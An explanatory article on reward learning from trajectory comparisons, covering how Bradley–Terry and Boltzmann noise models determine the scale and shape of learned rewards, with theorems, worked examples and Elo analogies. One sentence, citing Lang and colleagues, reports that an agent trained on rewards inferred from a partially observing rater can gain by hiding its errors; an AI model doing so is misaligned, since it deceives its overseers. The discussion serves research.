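# How models of noisy choice fix the scale of rewards learned from trajectory comparisons

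## Trajectory comparisons and the standard model of noisy choice

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers an objective from human behaviour or judgements, so nobody has to specify it by hand. Comparisons are one of the field's main sources of evidence. A person, the rater, looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. From many such answers, one algorithm estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to every step of behaviour, and a second algorithm trains an agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. The rater never supplies a number, so whether the answers can determine the size of the rewards, as well as the ranking of behaviours, depends on what one assumes about the rater's inconsistencies.

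### Rewards, trajectories and returns

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function R assigns the number R(s, a, s′) to that transition. In a driving simulator, the state might be the positions and speeds of the cars, the action a movement of the wheel or the brake, and the reward a small positive number for each metre of progress and a large negative number for a collision. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one.

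The return of a trajectory, G for short, is the sum of the rewards along it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the discounted form

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the start adds 8.1 to the return. The reward gap between two trajectories is the difference between their returns.

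Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected comparisons of this kind for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips. For each pair they chose a clip, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of the raters' time. The return of a clip was the undiscounted sum of its rewards, which amounts to assuming that the rater does not care when in the clip something happens.

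A reward function has a scale and a shape. Suppose a robot fetches coffee, and three fragments show it spilling the cup, delivering it late and delivering it on time, with returns of 0, 2 and 3. Multiplying every reward by ten turns these into 0, 20 and 30. The scale of the rewards is this common positive factor. Their shape is the ratios between reward gaps, which the multiplication does not change. In both versions, the step from spilled to late is twice the step from late to on time. Returns of 0, 1 and 3 would put the fragments in the same order but have a different shape, because the first step would be half the second. Adding 5 to all three returns would change neither scale nor shape, and no comparison could reveal it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

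Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, so the change in return depends only on the first state and, for a fragment, also on its last state and length. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and co-authors (1999) with the proof that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

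### The Bradley–Terry formula

Show the same close pair to a rater twice, or to two raters, and the answers may differ. The standard model assumes that the chance of each answer depends on the reward gap alone. With A ≻ B for "the rater prefers A to B", it reads

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / T)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, and the temperature T is a positive number that sets how noisy the answers are.

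Boltzmann choice is a rule for any number of options. The rater picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(G(i)/T) / (exp(G(1)/T) + exp(G(2)/T) + … + exp(G(n)/T)),

so that each option's chance is proportional to the exponential of its return divided by T. The name and the word "temperature" come from physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability that a system in contact with a heat bath is in a state of given energy. For two options A and B, dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(G(A)/T) leaves 1/(1 + exp((G(B) − G(A))/T)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

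Many papers work with β = 1/T instead and multiply the gap by β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call β the rationality coefficient, while Skalse and colleagues call it the inverse temperature. A high β, and so a low T, means a consistent rater. Confusingly, some authors use "temperature" for β itself, and Ghosal and colleagues warn that the same symbol can stand for either quantity.

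The model becomes simplest in terms of odds. If the rater prefers A with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Substituting the formula for p gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = (G(A) − G(B)) / T.

The log-odds are therefore the reward gap counted in units of T. A few values show how fast agreement with the better option rises:

| Reward gap divided by T | Odds for the better option | Probability of choosing it |
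|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Each additional T in the gap adds less to the probability than the one before. The first adds 23 percentage points, the second 15 and the third 7. At a gap of ten times T, the model predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000.

An exponent must be a pure number, so T must have the same unit as the return. If rewards are measured in metres of progress, T is a length. A rater with a T of 5 metres has an 88% chance of preferring a clip with 10 metres more progress. In centimetres, the gap is 1,000 and T is 500, which gives the same 88%.

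In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire works out the choice probabilities at the extremes of T. As T approaches zero, the rater always picks the option with the highest return, however small its lead, and exact ties split evenly. As T grows without limit, every option becomes equally likely whatever its return, so the rater picks each of two trajectories with probability one half. At values of T between these extremes, raters can be nearly always right about large differences and often wrong about small ones.

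### Where the logistic curve comes from

The logistic function follows from a simple model of perception that economists call a random utility model. The rater perceives the returns G(A) and G(B) with some error, as G(A) + ε(A) and G(B) + ε(B), where ε(A) and ε(B) are independent random numbers. The rater then always picks the trajectory whose perceived return is larger.

Let each error follow a Gumbel distribution of scale T. Statisticians use this skewed bell curve for extremes, such as the highest flood of a year. The probability that such an error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/T)). Write Δ for the reward gap G(A) − G(B), and suppose first that the error on A has some particular value x. The rater then picks A exactly when the error on B is smaller than x + Δ, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(x + Δ)/T)). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of x, weighted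 by the Gumbel density (1/T) exp(−x/T) exp(−exp(−x/T)). With the substitution u = exp(−x/T) the average becomes

P(A ≻ B) = ∫ exp(−u (1 + exp(−Δ/T))) du, with u running from 0 to infinity,

and this integral equals 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)). That is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scale of the perceptual error in the place of the temperature. Put differently, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of scale T follows a logistic distribution of scale T. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, obtain their model of language-model raters in the same way.

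In this derivation, T sets the size of the noise in the perceived returns. Each perceived return has a standard deviation of about 1.28 T around its average, and the perceived gap has one of about 1.81 T. Gumbel errors have a nonzero average, but it is the same for both errors, so it cancels in the gap.

The two-option formula extends to more options through a second useful property of the Gumbel distribution, which Heckman (2023) lists in *Probabilistic Choice Models*: the largest of several independent Gumbel variables of equal scale is also a Gumbel variable. The highest noisy return among the alternatives to option i is therefore distributed like that of a single option whose return before noise is T times the logarithm of the sum of exp(G(j)/T) over all the alternatives j. Substituting this return into the two-option formula gives Boltzmann choice.

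The mathematics doesn't determine what the error represents. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for that year's economics prize, contrasts two readings. In the psychological reading, an individual's choices are themselves random. In the econometric reading, each person chooses deterministically, and the error covers whatever the analyst does not know about the people and options. The formula then describes what fraction of a population picks each option. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, take a similar view of people who label text for language models. Each annotator has a fixed personal bias, and the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. On that reading, a high T reflects disagreement between people, each of whom might answer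 the same pair identically every time. The Gumbel assumption is substantive on either reading, because errors with another distribution give a different curve.

### Chess ratings as a scale built from winning chances

Chess players have used a scale of this kind for decades. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system in which only differences between ratings count, and as Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of D points the stronger player's expected score, with a draw as half a win, is

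1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Rewriting the power of ten in the Elo formula as a power of e gives the Bradley–Terry formula with T = 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. A player with a 174-point lead has an expected score of 73%, just as a trajectory whose reward is higher by T has a 73% chance of being preferred.

The 400 in Elo's formula comes from an earlier US Chess Federation convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the federation already used 200-point playing classes under a rougher system that Kenneth Harkness devised in 1950, and Elo made a gap of one class correspond to a winning chance of about 75% for the stronger player. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, whose base-ten logarithm is 0.477. Rounding that to 0.5 raises the chance to 76% and makes the divisor in the formula 400, twice the class width. If Elo had used 800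 instead, the rating gaps between players would be twice as large, but the predictions would be the same.

So a rating point has no meaning apart from results, but once the convention is in place, anything that affects results can be measured in points. In a database of about 2.1 million games between players rated 2,000 or more, Berg found that White scored on average 0.04 more per game than the formula predicts. Adding 35 points to White's rating removes the error, so moving first is worth 35 points.

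### From Thurstone to trajectory comparisons

The underlying idea comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that people report which impression was stronger. He assumed that this variation follows a normal distribution. Two years later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used what amounts to the Bradley–Terry model to evaluate tournament results, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently presented it as a statistical method for paired comparisons. In their model, every item has a positive strength, and the probability that i beats j is the strength of i divided by the sum of the two strengths. Replacing each strength with exp(G/T) gives the logistic form.

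In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same family of formulas from an axiom, without modeling errors. He required that the odds of choosing one item over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Choice probabilities must then be proportional to fixed positive weights, whose logarithms correspond to G/T. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden connected the formula with economic theory and applied it to problems such as how people travel to work. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak.

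Christiano and colleagues brought this line of work to deep reinforcement learning. They had a neural network assign a reward to each step of a clip, put the total rewards of the two clips into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trained the network to maximize the probability of the raters' answers. They compared the result to Elo ratings, with clips in place of players. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward is. Under this assumption, the predicted probability that a rater chooses the clip with the higher total reward levels off at 95%.

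The same formula remains standard. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to pairs of driving trajectories, for which annotators indicate the more ethically appropriate one. Liu and colleagues present it as a widely used model for language models, with a prompt as the state and a response as the action. Few of these formulas contain a temperature. Dong and colleagues include one but set it to 1 for simplicity. Christiano and colleagues leave it out, which Ghosal and colleagues observe is equivalent to setting it to 1. A learned reward gap of 1 then means that raters prefer the better clip 73% of the time, the same rate that a gap of 174 rating points implies in chess. The rewards are in units of the raters' own noise, whose size in any other unit is usually unknown.

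## What a noiseless ranking leaves open and what logistic choice settles

Suppose first that a rater makes no mistakes. The temperature is zero, the trajectory with the higher return wins every comparison, and the rater reports exact ties as ties. With unlimited answers, a learning system can rank all the trajectories but learns nothing about the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c also multiplies every return by c, because a return is a sum of rewards, discounted or not. Since c·G(A) exceeds c·G(B) exactly when G(A) exceeds G(B), the rater gives the same answer to every question. The learning system therefore cannot distinguish the coffee robot's returns of 0, 2 and 3 from returns of 0, 20 and 30.

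Economists who study consumers know the same limit. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), someone who knows the value of every alternative always picks the best one, so an observer learns how they rank the alternatives but not how strongly they prefer one to another.

The ranking of the three coffee fragments does not determine the shape either, since returns of 0, 1 and 3 would fit the ranking equally well. Comparisons within other sets of trajectories can narrow the shape down or fix it completely.

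### How comparisons of sums bound the ratios

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a positive reward a for each small box it moves and a positive reward b for each large one, with no discounting and no limit on the number of boxes. A rater prefers five large boxes to seven small ones, so 5b > 7a, and b is more than 1.4 times a. The rater also prefers ten small boxes to seven large ones, so 10a > 7b, and b is less than 1.43 times a. Comparisons between longer fragments can narrow this range as far as one likes, but all the inequalities still hold if a and b are both multiplied by 100.

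A tie between two trajectories can give the exact ratio of two rewards. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with one state and two actions, in which one step of action a₂ is worth as much as two steps of action a₁. Two steps of a₁ return R(a₁) + γR(a₁), so R(a₂) = (1 + γ)R(a₁). At γ = 0.9, the reward for a₂ must be 1.9 times the reward for a₁, and the ranking leaves only their scale open.

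Not every environment allows such sums. If the episode ends after the coffee robot makes one delivery, no fragment contains more than one of the three rewards. The rater can still show whether each reward is positive, negative or zero by comparing a delivery with an empty fragment, which has no steps and a return of zero. But rewards of 0, 2 and 500 would produce the same answers as rewards of 0, 2 and 3.

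Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues shows that every environment lies within these extremes. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions and a known discount rate, and it assumes a noiseless ranking of all fragments that can occur, whatever their length. Such a ranking never fixes the scale or restricts the rewards of transitions that cannot occur. It always fixes the order of single-step rewards, because the rater can compare one-step fragments with each other, and their signs, because the rater can compare each of these fragments with the empty fragment. How much more of the shape it fixes depends on the environment.

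The lengths of the fragments also matter. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, construct environments in which a ranking of fragments of one fixed length does not identify even the best route. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in one step with a reward of −10, or by a two-step detour with a reward of −4 per step, and the rater sees only one-step clips. The detour is better, with a total of −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the total would be −12 and the direct route would be better. In both cases the rater prefers either detour step to the direct step, so the answers are identical. Comparing the whole detour with the direct route would show which is better, but that requires fragments of different lengths.

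Raters may also compare complete episodes, from the start onwards. Theorem 3.11 shows that a noiseless ranking of these episodes leaves open the scale, the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach, and potential-based shaping in which the potential Φ has the same value k in every starting state. Such shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory by k, so it cannot change the order of the trajectories. These changes always preserve the ranking, and in some environments other changes do too. For the coffee robot with its single delivery, for example, rewards of 0, 2 and 500 again give the same order. Skalse and colleagues leave a full list of such changes as an open problem.

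### How lotteries fix the shape

A ranking of outcomes can contain too little information for decisions under risk. Knox and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0, and the risky action is equally likely to lead to a loss, with a reward of −10, or a win. If the win has a reward of 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 and is the better choice. If the win has a reward of 9, the risky action has an expected reward of −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a noiseless rater who compares the three outcomes puts the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so the agent could not determine the better action even from unlimited comparisons.

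A standard remedy from utility theory is to let people choose between lotteries, which here are probability distributions over trajectories. A researcher offers the rater a choice between the safe outcome and a lottery that wins with probability p and otherwise loses, and varies p until the rater is indifferent. A rater who compares expected returns is indifferent at p = 10/21, or about 0.476, if the win is worth 11, and at p = 10/19, or about 0.526, if it is worth 9. The point of indifference gives the ratio between two reward gaps, from loss to safe outcome and from safe outcome to win. It does not give the size of the gaps, since the rater is also indifferent at 10/21 when the rewards are −100, 0 and 110.

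John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences between lotteries determine a person's utilities up to a positive factor and an added constant. In Theorem 3.12, Skalse and colleagues extend this result to trajectories. A noiseless ranking of all lotteries over complete trajectories leaves open only the scale, potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. The ranking therefore determines the returns up to a positive factor and an added constant in every environment. This result rests on the strong assumption that the rater judges lotteries by expected return alone and without error.

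### From choice frequencies to reward gaps

Now let the rater make mistakes in the way that the Bradley–Terry model describes. The log-odds then equal the reward gap divided by T, and the proof is short. With Δ for the gap and p for the probability that the rater prefers A, the probability of the opposite answer is

1 − p = exp(−Δ/T) / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)) = p · exp(−Δ/T).

Dividing p by this gives

p/(1 − p) = exp(Δ/T).

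Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives

Δ = T · log(p/(1 − p)).

Each step also works in reverse, so every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one reward gap. A learner that knows T and the exact value of p can calculate the gap, whereas a noiseless answer would give only its sign. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the choice probabilities for all pairs in a set of trajectories determine every return up to one common constant. That is enough to find the optimal policy, because adding the same constant to every return does not change which policy has the highest expected return.

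Noise in the rater's answers helps the learner choose between the safe and the risky action. A rater with a T of 10 prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73% of the time. The same rater prefers the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, but only 71% of the time if it is worth 9. The risky action is better exactly when the rater prefers the win to the safe outcome more often than the safe outcome to the loss. The frequencies of ordinary answers reveal the relative sizes of the reward differences, so the learner can choose between the actions without asking about any lottery or knowing T.

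### Which constants remain free

The log-odds give differences between returns. Whether these differences determine the rewards for single steps again depends on which trajectories the rater compares.

Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues assumes a known T and comparisons between all fragments that can occur, including the empty one. When the rater compares a single step with the empty fragment, the reward gap is simply the reward for that step, so

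R(s, a, s′) = T · log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the rater prefers the step to nothing. With T = 1, a step that the rater prefers to nothing 88% of the time has a reward of 2, and one that the rater prefers 12% of the time has a reward of −2. The same calculation works for every transition that can occur. It leaves neither the scale nor an added constant open, because the empty fragment has a return of zero under every reward function.

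Asking a person to compare a clip with no clip would be odd, and Skalse and colleagues point out that their result depends on very flexible comparisons. Comparing fragments of different lengths can often provide the same information. If fragment B repeats the n steps of fragment A and then adds one more, their discounted returns differ by γⁿ times the reward for the extra step, so the learner can divide the difference by γⁿ to recover that reward.

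Comparisons of complete trajectories, which start in a starting state and run to the end, give less information. The learner can choose one trajectory as a reference and calculate how far every other return lies above or below its return, but the reference's return remains unknown. Theorem 3.9 shows that, when T is known, these comparisons determine the rewards up to potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, except that the rewards of unreachable transitions remain entirely undetermined. Unlike in the noiseless theorems, the scale is determined.

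The shaping leaves more freedom in the individual rewards than in the returns. For example, suppose the reward rises by γ for every step into a state that the agent passes through mid-episode, and falls by 1 for every step out of it. The two changes cancel after discounting, so the return of every complete trajectory stays the same. Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore do not show when in an episode the reward arrives. This is harmless for an agent that acts in the same environment, since shaping preserves the optimal policies. The arbitrary rewards of unreachable transitions, however, can do damage if the agent later moves to an environment where it can reach them.

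Comparisons between clips of equal length leave open a constant added to the reward for every step. If both clips have n steps and rewards are undiscounted, adding c to every reward raises both returns by nc, which cancels in the difference. With discounting, both returns rise by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), which also cancels. Knox and colleagues show that this constant can reverse the objective when the agent influences how long an episode lasts. In one of their grid worlds, each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest path. If every reward rises by 2, each step earns 1, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Both reward functions give the same predicted answer frequencies for every pair of equally long clips. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes of a task to have the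 same length.

In the usual comparisons of language model responses, a whole response counts as one step and both responses answer the same prompt. The free constant can then differ from prompt to prompt. The discount rate γ also has no effect, because the return is a single reward multiplied by γ⁰ = 1.

Separate groups of comparisons leave further constants open. If raters compare town clips only with town clips and motorway clips only with motorway clips, each group has its own constant, and the gap between a town clip and a motorway clip stays unknown. For estimates from finite data, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that you can get from any item to any other by a chain in which each item has beaten the next at least once. If one group wins every comparison with the rest, the condition fails and the fitted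 gap between them grows without limit.

### Three trajectories and the additivity test

A small example separates what the log-odds settle from what they take from the assumed T. A rater compares three trajectories many times and prefers A to B with a frequency of 0.731, and B to C with a frequency of 0.881. The odds are 2.72 to 1 and 7.4 to 1, and their logarithms are 1 and 2. Each gap is T times its logarithm:

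| Assumed T | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Gap between A and C | Predicted frequency of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.953 |

At either temperature, the step from C to B is twice the step from B to A. The prediction for A over C is also the same, because it depends on the gap between them divided by T, which is 3 in both rows.

Now suppose the rater also compares A with C directly. Under the logistic model, the other two frequencies imply log-odds of 3 for this comparison, or a frequency of about 0.953. If the observed frequency is 0.90, the log-odds are only 2.2, and no rewards can fit all three frequencies at any temperature. If the observed frequency is 0.953, the logistic model fits all three, and it fits equally well with T = 1 and T = 10.

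More generally, the test requires log-odds to add up along every chain of comparisons, so the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, on a connected set of comparisons, a reward for each item exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop. The test does not constrain T, because sums that are zero stay zero when all the log-odds are multiplied by a common factor. The number of independent checks grows quickly with the number of trajectories. Ten trajectories form 45 pairs, but nine reward gaps determine all 45 log-odds, so 36 of them are predictions.

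Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, express the same condition in terms of odds. The Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if each item can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of choosing any item i over any item j equal h(i)/h(j). In the example, h is 20.1 for A, 7.4 for B and 1 for C.

Data can meet this condition even if no rater perceives returns with Gumbel errors. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly when someone draws the "preferred" response to a prompt from one source and, independently, the "rejected" response from another. Each response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Passing an additivity test is therefore much stronger evidence about the form of the choice probabilities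 than about the process that produced them. If the preferred response is instead an edited version of the rejected one, the two are no longer independent, and the model may not fit.

Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Here each score measures a model's overall appeal. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, which allow 43 independent loops. Sampling error alone would make the loop sums differ from zero, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it for comparison. No scores could reproduce 4.2% of the variation in the real log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations. Only one in 20 simulations exceeded 3.5%.

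This is fairly strong statistical evidence that no set of scores generated the votes, but the misfit is small. After allowing for sampling error, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The result is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. The votes pool many people and prompts, which can break additivity even if each person follows the model.

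A Bradley–Terry fit still produces rewards when the test fails. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward gaps can then depend on which pairs the raters saw. In a simulation with data that violated the model, the learned scores stabilized as the number of comparisons grew, but after 131,072 comparisons the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that satisfied the model.

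### Why noisier answers can carry more information

Skalse and colleagues show that, in their setting, comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave strictly less of the reward function open than noiseless ones, so a learner can find out more from a rater who makes mistakes than from one who does not. A two-pan balance works in a similar way. In still air it always tips towards the heavier object, however small or large the difference in weight. In a gusty draught it sometimes tips the wrong way, more often when the weights are close. Someone who counts how often this happens can work out the difference, provided they know how strong the gusts are.

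The information about the size of a gap is in how often raters choose each option, and a single answer contains almost none of it. Xing measured this using an existing data set of 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known for every pair. One answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Repeating a question helps because the rate of agreement between answers depends on the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers to the same question agree 50% of the time if the gap is zero, 61% if it is T, and 79% if it is 2T. A noiseless rater always repeats their previous answer, so asking again adds no information.

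More noise helps only up to a point, because at a very high T the frequencies are all so close to one half that their differences become too small to measure. Xing gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a quantity, for a single answer about the reward gap. With T known and no bias towards either option, it is p(1 − p)/T². The number of answers needed to measure a gap with a standard error of 10% follows from this formula:

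| Reward gap divided by T | Probability of choosing the better option | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | about 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

For estimating the size of a given reward gap between two options, the most useful rater picks the better option about 92% of the time. A much more consistent rater makes too few mistakes to give a good estimate, and a much less consistent one makes nearly as many mistakes as correct choices. If the aim is only to learn which option is better, more consistency always helps.

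Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar effect in demonstrations, where the learner watches a person act. They proved that in some tasks with one state and two actions, a perfectly rational person behaves identically under every candidate reward function, so the learner learns nothing from the behaviour. This happens, for example, if one action is always better and the candidates differ only in how much better it is. A person who follows Boltzmann choice takes the better action more often when its advantage is larger, and the exact probabilities identify the reward function. In simulations with random environments, Boltzmann choice with a rationality coefficient of 10 also led to better inferences than perfect rationality, as long as the learner used the correct model of the person.

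These advantages depend on conditions that real comparisons only partly meet. The theorems for Boltzmann comparisons treat T as given. A learner that assumes a T ten times too large calculates gaps that are ten times too large, although their ratios are still correct. The theorems also require the exact probability for every pair, which can only be measured by repeating each comparison without limit. In practice, a neural network predicts the frequencies for new pairs from answers about similar ones. Errors in these predictions cause errors in the gaps, which can be large when a choice is nearly certain. At T = 1, a probability of 99% means a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% means a gap of 6.9.

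The model must also correctly describe what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues analyse raters who observe only part of what happens and fill in the rest from their beliefs. When the trajectory fully determines the observations, a learner that ignores the rater's partial view recovers the returns that the trajectories appear to the rater to have. An agent trained on those returns can gain by hiding its errors.

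Finally, the chance of a mistake must depend on the reward gap in a known way. Suppose a rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of the trajectories. The better option then wins 90% of comparisons whether the gap is tiny or enormous, so the frequencies reveal only the ranking. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model would infer the same gap of 2.2 T for every pair. *Time Will Tell* (2018) states the general problem in economics that choices do not reveal the structure of preferences without assumptions about the structure of the noise.

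## How much depends on the assumed form of the noise

The link function turns a reward gap into a choice probability. The logistic function is one example. For the rater who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the link function is a step from 10% for negative gaps to 90% for positive ones. What a learner can find out about the rewards depends on what it can assume about the link function.

### Errors that ignore the size of the gap

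We can learn only a ranking from the wrong-button rater's answers. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, proves a general version of this result. If we assume only that the chance of choosing A over B never falls when the value of A rises, and never rises when the value of B rises, then any strictly increasing transformation of the values, such as cubing them all, fits the same frequencies once the curve changes to match.

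A rater who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the pair, still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, a common check on choice data. The check requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. This rater passes because all three rates are 90%.

Real people may be closer to this rater than the logistic model suggests. In Pan's *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, people chose repeatedly between the same pairs of prospects. The results contradicted the hypothesis that the chance of choosing a prospect rises with the strength of the preference for it, but supported a looser dependence on the two utilities, of the kind Ryan studies. This was only one laboratory experiment, and its subjects were not judging video clips. If the finding held for clips too,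 we could not recover even the shape of the rewards from answer frequencies in ordinary comparisons.

Lotteries would still reveal the ratio of the reward gaps. In the earlier gamble, a win is worth 11 and a loss −10, while the safe outcome is worth 0. A wrong-button rater who judges lotteries by expected return picks the gamble 10% of the time when its chance of winning is below 10/21, and 90% of the time when it is above. The jump occurs at the indifference point, so the learner gets the same ratio as it would from a noiseless rater.

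### An unknown curve that rises with the gap

Now suppose that the choice probability does rise with the reward gap everywhere, but nobody knows the curve. Two pairs with the same choice frequency must then have the same gap, and a pair with a higher frequency must have a larger one. A researcher can therefore measure gaps by counting equal steps. Suppose the coffee robot can also deliver cups that are slightly late or slightly spilled, and the researcher finds a chain of fragments from spilled to late in which raters prefer each fragment to the one before it 60% of the time. If that chain has four steps, and a similar chain from late to on time has two, the first gap is twice the second, whatever reward gap a frequency of 60% corresponds to.

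In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu found conditions that guarantee such a scale. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states them as two axioms. With P(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B, they are:

- The quadruple condition: for any four options, P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D).
- Solvability: if P(A, B) ≥ π ≥ P(A, C) for some π between 0 and 1, there is an option E with P(A, E) = π.

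The quadruple condition reflects a fact about subtraction. If G(A) − G(B) is at least G(C) − G(D), then adding G(B) − G(C) to both sides shows that G(A) − G(C) is at least G(B) − G(D). The wrong-button rater breaks the condition. If fragments A, B and C are ranked from best to worst, P(A, B) and P(A, C) are both 90%. The condition then requires P(A, A) to be at least P(B, C), but P(A, A) is 50% by convention and P(B, C) is 90%.

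Solvability requires a set of options rich enough that the choice frequencies they can produce have no gaps. Ryan's standard example is a set of lotteries, whose probabilities one can adjust as finely as one likes.

Under these two conditions there is a utility function u such that P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D). *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) notes that any two such functions differ only by a positive factor and an added constant (a positive affine transformation). The frequencies therefore fix the shape of the returns, but not their scale, even if the curve is unknown. Multiplying all returns by ten and stretching the curve horizontally by ten leaves every probability unchanged. The logistic model also leaves the scale open until a value for T is assumed.

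### What a finite set of trajectories leaves open

With finitely many options, choice frequencies can only narrow a return to a range unless the curve is known. In the earlier example with three trajectories, raters chose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 88% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. If the curve is unknown, only the order of these frequencies is informative: the gap from B to C is larger than the gap from A to B, and the gap from A to C is larger than both. If the return of C is set to 0 and that of A to 1, the return of B can be anything between 0.5 and 1. The logistic link gives 0.67, but the raters' answers alone provide no reason to prefer that value to others in the range.

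More trajectories narrow such ranges. Davidson and Marschak point out that n options give n(n − 1)/2 frequencies, and that the order of these frequencies gives a list of inequalities between utility gaps, with only n unknown utilities. Ten trajectories, for example, give 45 frequencies. Sometimes the inequalities have no solution, and checking the quadruple condition is not enough to detect this. Ryan credits Scott (1964) with showing that data can satisfy the condition even when no utility function fits them, so the researcher has to test all the inequalities together.

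Unanimous choices cause problems even in rich sets. People always choose six cents over five and a large sum over nothing. Inferring the gaps from these equal frequencies would make the gap between five and six cents equal to the gap between nothing and a large sum. Davidson and Marschak call this absurd, so they exclude probabilities of 0 and 1. The same problem can arise with trajectories. If two driving clips are identical except that the car in one gets a small scratch, nearly every rater will prefer the other clip, and a learner that uses only choice frequencies will assign the scratch a very large penalty.

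Ryan considers this failure with obviously inferior options a major limitation of models based on utility differences. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a broader class of cases in which strong stochastic transitivity fails. No increasing function of the utility gap alone can fit these cases, because the amount of noise also depends on which two options people are comparing.

### Logistic, normal and other curves

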